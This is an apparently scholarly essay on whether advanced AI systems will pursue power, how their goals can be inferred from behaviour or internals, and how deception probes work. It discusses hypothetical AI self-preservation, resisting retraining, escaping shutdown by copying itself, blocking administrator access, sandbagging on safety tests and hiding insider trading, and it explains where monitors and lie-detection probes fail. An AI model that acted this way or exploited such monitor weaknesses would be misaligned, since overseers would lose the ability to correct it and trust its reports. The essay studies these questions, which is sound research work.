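Even if the human-like Assistant character explains nearly everything a model does now, heavy optimisation may weaken it. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches to a problem and training strengthens those that get good results, whether or not they fit the character. If some inhuman way of working solves more problems, enough of this training should favour it, and the character might remain only in conversation, where people can see it.

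The existing evidence cannot rule this out, because it comes from models that have had a limited amount of this training. Marks and colleagues found that models keep many, but not all, of their earlier representations after the second phase. They are also unsure whether the theory implies that a model's chain of thought will remain readable. It should if the model treats that text as the Assistant's thinking, but perhaps not if it treats the text as scratch work for producing the Assistant's answer. They want researchers to study how well the theory holds as models get larger and training increases. Until that is done, inheritance is a reasonable guide to today's chatbots but a less reliable one to systems that developers optimise much harder for results.

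### Goals that would help almost any agent

Bostrom's remaining route needs much less information about the system. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble.

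His own version, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals because reaching these would help with a wide range of final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more computers.

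These predictions assume that the system has a goal extending into the future and is good at working out how to achieve it, so Bostrom expects them to become more reliable as intelligence increases. He also notes that software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy continues to pursue the goal. A monitor that looks only for a program resisting its own shutdown could miss this kind of self-preservation. Bostrom adds that an agent may have reason to change its final goals, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

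Observing present models is a poor test of the instrumental convergence thesis, because the behavior it predicts can have other explanations. Marks and colleagues predict that Claude, which dislikes answering harmful requests, would also dislike being retrained to answer them, because a person with that dislike would. Instrumental convergence leads to the same prediction, because retraining would make the model less likely to achieve its present goal. A model that resisted retraining could also be imitating stories in which AIs resist it.

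### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the thesis. They considered an agent that moves between states, each with a numerical reward, and asked which choices are best for most ways of assigning the rewards.

A small decision tree shows the idea. There are three prizes, and the agent gets only one:

- On day 1 it can take prize *a* or wait.
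- On day 2 it can take prize *b* or wait.
- On day 3 it takes prize *c*.

Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent in some order, and it doesn't mind waiting. Prize *a* is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so taking it is the best first move in those two and waiting is best in the other four. With n prizes, waiting is best in a fraction (n − 1)/n of the orders, or 90 per cent for ten prizes.

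Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of environments, reward functions tend to favour choices that leave more outcomes open. Roughly, if one choice leaves open every outcome that another does, or an equivalent set, plus some others, then for any assignment of rewards to outcomes, at least half of its rearrangements favour the choice that leaves more open. If being switched off leaves an agent with one outcome and staying on leaves it with several, most reward functions favour staying on.

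The theorem applies to agents that choose optimally, which trained networks may not do. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. If developers have trained an agent to value *a* most, it will take *a*, however many other reward functions favour waiting. The tree also leaves out reasons to take the first decent prize, such as an agent losing something by waiting or the chance that it might not survive until day 3.

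### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that resources or power would be useful to an AI, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. His objection centres on the drawbacks of pursuing them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. Thorstad also separates the two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and predictions about behaviour require the second.

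To test it, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. He represents them with a function that gives each possible world (a complete way things might turn out) a number for how well it satisfies her. He assumes that all worlds have the same expected value, that values above and below the average are equally likely, and that learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the others. He also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. She might want the digits of pi but prefer not to interrupt her calculations to turn humanity into computers. He notes that Turner and colleagues start from a setting that leaves out such preferences.

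Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

E(A) = Σ_W D(W) · P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she performs act A. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. With three or more acts, however, some can be likelier choices than others, and he finds three tendencies of this kind.

The first tendency is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values come from a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the square root of Σ_W P_A(W)². This square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. The uncertain act averages two random values, so it is less often very good. Given two certain acts and this uncertain one, Sia chooses the uncertain act about 30 per cent of the time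 and each certain act about 35 per cent. The effect is small and not obviously connected with anything on Bostrom's list. Sia may leave more to chance by making herself smarter, since she can't foresee what she would do afterwards.

The second tendency is for Sia to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two random values, and if she changes them, she gets a third. If all three values have the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three.

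The third tendency is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow's example is a longer version of the decision tree about prizes, and he agrees that Sia will probably wait. But he denies that this amounts to self-preservation. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more choices, so if her desires are random and other things are equal, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, even though playing may kill her.

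Gallow and Turner agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that random goals favour keeping options open. Gallow adds that keeping options open may not mean seeking power in real decisions, and that a tendency may raise the probability of an act without making it likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI might want power too weakly to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without trying to obliterate all its rivals.

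### Replies to Gallow

Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), a year before publication. One reader objected that Gallow's equal odds apply to comparisons between two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns the first step. In the tree with three prizes, "take *a*" and "wait, then take *b*" are equally likely to be the better plan, but two of the three plans begin with waiting. Similarly, most of the best plans for changing the world might begin with improving one's technology, even if no such plan is more likely than not to beat a given alternative. Gallow replied that there may be more plans of this kind but they also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger.

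The reader then proposed a case in which neither effect applies. The agent knows exactly what its acts will do and always has the same number of options, but better technology lets it make larger changes to the world. Whether technology helps in this case depends on another of Gallow's assumptions, that the values an agent gives to different worlds are independent. A second reader objected that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. Suppose that without technology Sia can reach two worlds so alike that she values them equally, and with technology she can reach two very different ones. She has two options either way, but the four worlds have only three independent values, and two of those belong to the worlds she can reach with technology. Technology therefore leads to the best world two times out of three. I think this is a good reply. It restores some of Bostrom's prediction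 without assuming any particular goal, though it still leaves out what Sia would have to give up to acquire the technology.

Gallow doesn't answer it in the later version. He changed the title from a question into a thesis, but he kept the independence assumption, the five propositions and the abstract's conclusion that his results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. One of the few changes in wording makes the text less accurate. In the draft's closing discussion, he wrote that some of Sia's choices are predictable with better than chance odds, which he changed to "better than even odds" in the later manuscript. In an example he gives in both versions, one of three acts has a 38 per cent chance of being chosen, which is better than chance but not better than even.

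Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither of the two main kinds of account in the literature supports a dangerous form of convergence. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely than it would be under some alternative, so the answer depends on which alternative is used. For an AI that calculates pi, spending an hour acquiring computers may be better than sitting idle but worse than calculating. Defenders can reply that decision theory doesn't need a separate notion of promotion, because it compares each act's expected utility with that of every alternative. That reply works for formal versions of the argument like Turner's, but it helps the informal argument less, because the informal argument usually mentions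 the benefits of resources without saying what the agent would otherwise be doing.

Even the tendency to keep one's goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Another reader of the draft raised the most damaging objection to these counting arguments. Developers do not draw goals at random from the set of all possible goals, so the distribution that matters is the one their training produces. This objection counts equally against using Turner's theorem or Gallow's as a forecast. Gallow grants at the start that a system trained for a task is more likely to aim at that task than at something arbitrary, and sets the point aside. Convergence arguments are still useful as a list of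 things to check for, but the likelihood of each depends on facts about training, and Bostrom's third route was supposed to work without those facts.

### Does there have to be a goal?

All three routes assume that the system will have goals and pursue them fairly consistently. In *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which builds on Gallow's distinction, the case for expecting AI to seek power depends partly on how rational advanced systems turn out to be. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities are often less coherent, so that a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

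Hägele and colleagues tested this by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the total variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

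Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, they also divided the attempts at each science question and each repair into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts succeeded about as often as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

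Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made errors that were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

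Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their numbers are only indirect evidence for this, partly because their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For the software repairs, each automated test counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes one test on a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. A model that passes nine times out of ten gets a high score of 0.9, even though it rarely fails. One that never passes scores 0 and counts as perfectly coherent, though it may simply lack the ability to succeed. This doesn't explain away the comparison between longer and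 shorter attempts, because their success rates were similar.

Exam questions also reveal little about goals, since a consistent mistake in chemistry is more likely to come from ignorance than from a wish to deceive. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers had no correct answer to measure bias against, so they measured how much the content of the answers varied. But an agent can vary its words and methods while aiming at the same result, as a chess player does from game to game.

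Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that consistently optimise one thing are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect one without considerable effort. Systems that can write French are also a vanishingly small fraction, but developers routinely produce them. Developers now put considerable effort into training models to complete long tasks, which rewards at least some consistency. Hägele and colleagues themselves exclude the important case of badly chosen training objectives. They worry that in that case systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, whereas they believe the objectives for their own tasks were close to what the developers intended.

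Hägele and colleagues also compare separate attempts, so their method can't distinguish a model with no goal from one that has a different goal each time. If the persona selection model is right, small differences in context could bring out a helpful character in one conversation and a vindictive one in the next. They would measure high variance across the two conversations, but the model could still pursue a harmful goal quite consistently within the second.

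## Can an AI's goals be read off its behaviour?

Once an AI system is running, people can try to infer its goals from what it does instead of guessing at them from theory. We often infer one another's goals this way, and economists infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases. AI researchers have automated the inference with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

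Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour depends on how good the agent is at getting what it wants. If a man walks into a glass door, we don't conclude that he wanted to hit it. Many versions of the method assume that the agent chooses well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour reveals nothing about an agent's goals if the observer assumes nothing about its rationality.

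### Two buttons

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants, by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns wants into actions. It takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation:

p(R) = π.

The planner includes all of the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The observer in this set-up knows the agent's complete policy and so can already predict everything the agent will do. The observer only has to work out which planner and reward produced that policy.

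Suppose the agent faces two buttons and always presses the left one. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | picks the lower reward |
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | ignores the reward and presses left |

The rational agent, the anti-rational agent and the reflex all press the left button every time. The rational agent does so because it likes the left button. The anti-rational agent hates the left button but reliably acts against its preferences, and the reflex has no preference.

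Watching the agent for longer doesn't rule out any of these explanations. If the observer electrifies the left button and the agent switches to the right one, the agent could be a rational one with a higher reward for right when the current is on, an anti-rational one with a lower reward for it, or a reflex with a second rule. Any policy can be explained as rational or anti-rational. The rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational one reverses the signs of those rewards and has the planner pick the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner that ignores its reward can follow the same policy under any reward function.

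Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Behaviour doesn't show whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because doubling changes no choices. As far as researchers can tell from watching an agent in only one environment, it might have any of several goals, but they can narrow these down by watching it in others. But even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every environment couldn't determine how to split its behaviour into a planner and a reward.

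### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists also meet this kind of ambiguity, and ignore it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Any experiment that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity. We reject the angels because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, and one might hope that it also rules out the anti-rational button-presser.

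Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A policy can be computed from any planner and reward that explain it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. An explanation in which the agent acts purely on reflex needs only that program and a brief instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to that minimum. An explanation in which the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does is about as short. Applied to a person, Occam's razor therefore favours the view that they never make mistakes or that they never want anything.

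A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour separates their desires from their mistakes, so it needs much more detail than one that doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include the size of each such effect and what the chocolate was really worth to the buyer. The buyer's behaviour alone doesn't show what it was worth. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it. They call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgements of rationality, and anyone who could define that formally would probably have solved the problem already.

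Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because reversing both planner and reward takes only a few extra instructions. This conclusion is less secure, because a few instructions can make a large difference. On the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. A preference for simplicity might therefore strongly favour one of the two explanations. But which one is shorter could depend on whether the programming language has a built-in instruction for picking the highest number or the lowest, which is a strange basis for deciding what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that their theorem fails in some contrived languages, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

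Armstrong and Mindermann say the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation can't supply these, much as facts about how things are don't settle how they ought to be. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what a third person wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few such assumptions, enough data could settle the rest.

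The programmers of a chess engine know its planner because they wrote its search procedure. Developers of a trained network don't have this kind of knowledge of its planner or its reward.

### Interpreting Karl

Philosophers had found a similar problem in inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. If a woman leaves her umbrella at home, she may expect sun and want to stay dry, or expect rain and want to get wet. An observer who knew what she believed could work out what she wanted, but her behaviour alone fits both explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how W. V. Quine had raised the problem for language, arguing that a translator who has only the behaviour and surroundings of people speaking an unknown language cannot arrive at a uniquely correct translation.

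David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing yet about his beliefs, his desires or what his words mean. He was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not describing a practical task. Donald Davidson, who had named the problem a year earlier, allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour.

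Both relied on charity, the assumption that the other person is mostly rational and mostly right. In Lewis's version, Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place, and does what would satisfy his desires if his beliefs were true. A charitable observer who knows that the woman has seen a blue sky will say that she expects sun and doesn't want to carry an umbrella.

Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Davidson would have agreed that interpreters need one. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he held that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without principles of coherence and rationality.

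Charity may still allow several interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires will interpret the same person in three ways. Lewis and Davidson hoped to get more precision from a theorem in decision theory. It shows that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can deduce degrees of belief and desire that represent those preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that if an interpreter relies on existing theorems of this kind, either the correct interpretation remains undetermined, the method doesn't apply to ordinary people, or it needs information that the interpreter can't get.

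### Charity towards a mind with no shared history

Evidence supports charity between humans. People share a biology and much of their upbringing, and someone we misjudge can tell us so. An AI may offer its interpreter none of this evidence, which would weaken some parts of charity more than others.

The easiest charitable assumption to defend is that an AI's beliefs are mostly true, because a system that predicts the world well must be getting a good deal right, whatever its goals. An interpreter can partly test the assumption that the system is rational by attributing beliefs and goals to it based on some of its choices and checking them against others. The assumption that it wants what we would want in its place is much weaker, because it requires the system to have basic values like ours, and competence is not evidence of that. Language models learned from human writing, which gives some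 reason to expect recognisable motives, but that reason would not apply to a system trained from scratch to control a chemical plant, for example.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revised his view and decided that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind rather than on his own. He compared Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494. In a defective calculator, that state might not have its normal effects, but we would still say that the register holds the number, because that is what the state means in calculators of this kind.

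It's unclear what an AI's kind would be. It could be all the copies of one model, all models with the same design, or all the systems that play a similar helpful character. Suppose a developer retrains one copy, and an internal state that used to lead to one action now leads to another. We could call the copy a faulty member of the old kind or the first member of a new one, and the choice could change what we say it wants. Lewis accepted that the attitudes themselves are indeterminate when they depend on the choice of kind and nothing determines which kind is correct. He added that if Karl were unique, it would be right to interpret him on his own. A radically new AI might be unique in this way, and its interpreters would have no normal cases to compare it with.

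### Attributing goals because they predict

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, set a standard that doesn't require a common history. In his intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and we are justified in doing so to the extent that it helps us predict the system's behaviour. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from physical laws and how it is built.

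*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so the mechanical description is better. For a thermostat, "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and informative.

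By Dennett's standard, saying that the button-presser wants to press left adds little, because "it presses left" predicts just as much. Anyone taking the stance assumes from the start that the system is rational, so they never consider the anti-rational explanation. Dennett therefore avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making the kind of assumption they say is necessary.

### Agent or device?

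Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by its outputs for given inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. The observer gives the two descriptions equal odds at first, then updates on the behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some errors. A device's next move depends on its last move and the square in front of it.

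The button-presser shows how much the result depends on the choice of descriptions. Suppose its only possible goals are to press one button or the other, and nothing else in its situation changes. After ten left presses, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give M_g and M_d the same value, 1/11, so the probability that it is an agent is still 50 per cent, as it would be after a million left presses. The formulas also make the goal of pressing right just as likely as that of pressing left, because they allow any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and an agent that aims to press right but always errs will press left every time.

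Suppose instead that there are ten buttons and the system presses the leftmost one ten times. The same formulas now give a probability of about 99.9 per cent that it is an agent, although the behaviour looks just as much like a reflex. This is because the agent descriptions cover only ten possible goals, while the device descriptions spread their probability over every possible mixture of ten buttons. Orseau and colleagues say their definition is relative to the observer, and here the observer's starting assumptions determine the result.

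### Degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. They choose a goal and, for each level of success at it, model an agent that reaches that level but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

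In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, while a mouse that always gets the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could make the score negative for any mouse that does worse than chance. That is sensible, but a negative score can't show whether the mouse is good at avoiding cheese or consistently bad at getting it.

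One of their theorems could help with monitoring. Roughly, if a system's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. People could therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome.

They do have to measure the right things. If they leave out the outcome the system is aiming at, its score may be misleadingly low. If they include the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score. The button-presser would count as perfectly directed at pressing left, and a language model could count as perfectly directed at whatever text it writes.

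Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but one of their examples doesn't support this. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. If every move is equally good, MacDermott and colleagues' method gives the mouse a goal-directedness score of 0, which seems right.

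Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more serious problem about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also mention a language model that blocks administrator access to its server. It might be trying to stop one particular command or all outside intervention, and a high score for the first goal would not rule out the second. They add that the calculations become intractable once agents respond to one another, as AI agents increasingly do.

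### Agency and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the problem from goals to agency as a whole. They start from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each of these conditions, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

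The boundary of a person holding a stick might include the stick, and that of a learning program might include its random number generator. Whether something causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if only the output has to change, but not if the rule itself has to change.

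Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. The argument doesn't make measurements of agency worthless, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and physicists can still measure it usefully because they know how to convert between frames. Nobody has conversion rules for agency, so two monitoring teams could disagree about whether a system is an agent without either having made a mistake. But Abel and colleagues overstate the difficulty for someone with a definite purpose when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. A team monitoring an AI for trouble, for example, can reject a frame in which rocks have goals because it wouldn't help them detect any. Abel and colleagues also suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames, which is close to Dennett's standard.

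### Changing the situation

Observers can also change what a system's actions do and see whether its behaviour changes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a system keeps pressing the left of two buttons, which turns on a lamp. The observer swaps the wires so that the right button turns on the lamp instead, and tells the system. The system was probably trying to turn on the lamp if it switches to the right button, and probably wasn't if it keeps pressing the left.

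This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the system might still be an anti-rational agent that hates the lamp, or a reflex with a rule about wiring. But they considered an observer who already knows the whole policy, and the people who monitor an AI have seen only a small part of it. Those people usually have to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour so far but predict different behaviour later, such as liking the lamp and liking the left button. Experiments can settle many of these questions, and simplicity is a reasonable guide to the rest. The difficulty is with situations that nobody can safely stage, such as giving the system real control of a power station.

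### Looking inside

A network that compares two values and a network with a fixed response could behave identically but compute differently. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) considers what it would take to infer a system's beliefs and goals from such computations. Researchers would have to identify whole propositions, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They would also have to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, since a system can predict a war without wanting one.

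Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Building such a log would require a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal about a particular thing. Most existing theories rely on what the state correlates with (information) or what it causes (use). Chalmers describes an experiment that provided both kinds of evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found activity that matched the pieces on the board. When they changed the activity to represent a different piece, the network's moves changed accordingly.

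A model's goals are harder to detect than its beliefs about a game board. Probes need training examples for which researchers already know the right answer, and researchers can't check a system's goal the way they can check a square on the board. Another technique breaks a network's activity into millions of separate features. In one model, researchers found a feature that was active when the model was sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a model can flatter people without having the goal of flattering them. A chain of thought may include goals in plain words, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of the model's real reasons. Chalmers expects this research to take decades.

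Researchers who could see all of an AI's internals would still have to interpret them. Suppose they open up the button-presser and find −1 stored for left, 0 stored for right, and a circuit that picks the lower number. They might take −1 to mean dislike. But if a state's effects determine what it represents, a state that reliably makes the system press left is a desire to press left, even though the stored number is negative. Chalmers thinks some principle linking belief, desire and action is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. This is a convincing reply to the anti-rational explanation, because it's hard to see what it would mean for a system to hate the left button if it always presses it.

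The reply works less well for agents that are only partly irrational. If a man keeps drinking coffee while trying to give it up, some of his behaviour fits one goal and some fits another, and the principle doesn't determine which parts are mistakes. The principle is also a philosophical claim that researchers use to interpret the activations, so they still need an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

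### When the true goal matters

A monitor may not need to know a system's true goal. If two explanations give the same predictions for everything the system will ever do, the monitor can use either one.

The difference matters when someone acts on the inferred goal. Readers of the post about angels gave the example of an AI that tries to help a man who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. Two views can fit his behaviour perfectly. The AI might decide that drinking coffee is his mistake and help him to stop, or that avoiding heroin is his mistake, since he would want more once he had tried it.

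Which explanation is right also matters when developers change the system. Suppose they give the button-presser a planner that always picks the higher reward, and leave its reward unchanged. If the system was a rational agent, it will keep pressing left. If it was anti-rational, it will switch to the right button, and if it had only a reflex, it may press either. Developers couldn't tell which to expect from the old system's behaviour, because all three explanations fit it.

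## What do today's detectors of deception and hidden aims presuppose?

Developers already monitor AI systems for deception and hidden aims, although there is no agreed way to establish what a system believes or wants. Some train probes on a model's activations. Others read its chain of thought, or have another model read it. Researchers outside the companies usually can't see the activations or the chain of thought, so they search public records of what AI systems have said and done. Each method works only if deception leaves a particular kind of sign.

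### How a probe works

To make a probe, researchers collect some examples that they label honest and others that they label deceptive. They run the model on all of them and record its activations, which at any point in the text are a long list of numbers, h. In one simple method, they average the lists for each label and subtract:

w = (average h, deceptive) − (average h, honest).

The list w is a direction in activation space, pointing from the average honest example to the average deceptive one. To score a new answer, the researchers multiply each number in its activations by the corresponding number in w and add up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 5) for honest answers and (4, 5) for deceptive ones. Then w is (2, 0), so an average honest answer scores 4 and an average deceptive one scores 8. If the threshold is halfway between them, at 6, an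 answer with activations (3.5, 9) scores 7 and is flagged as deceptive. Its unusually high second number doesn't affect the score, because the honest and deceptive averages have the same second number.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried several methods on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best separates the two sets of training examples, did best. The team tested the probes on situations unlike the training examples, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives their results as an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one,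 so guessing gives 0.5.

A probe can rank examples very well and still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Goldowsky-Dill's probe has a corrected detection rate of 73.2 per cent at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, among 100,000 answers the probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be real.

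Tightening a detector's threshold can make it miss many more cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents for deception under pressure, describes a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. It used activations from one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model replayed what another model, Gemini, had done, so it had no access to the internal state of the system that did the falsifying. The probe could still help an auditor, but its high AUROC is not evidence that it detected what Gemini believed.

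### Two explanations for the same score

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* explains that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of their training sets by putting the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. A probe that separates these examples might detect dishonesty, or it might detect only which instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar ambiguity in probes trained where the model is expected to answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would fit the data equally well. Interpreting the button-presser involves the same difficulty, but here the uncertainty is about what the monitor measures.

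Changing the situation can help here too. In one test from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the prompt is "What is 7+6?", with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. One response gives the correct answer in round brackets, and the other gives 11 in square brackets. A probe for truth should favour the first. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes favoured the second more often than not, and the exception failed completely on a different test.

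The same researchers had models play characters such as a flat-earther. When the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on opposite instructions had an AUROC of 0.862. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, so much of its earlier success probably came from the difference between the prompts.

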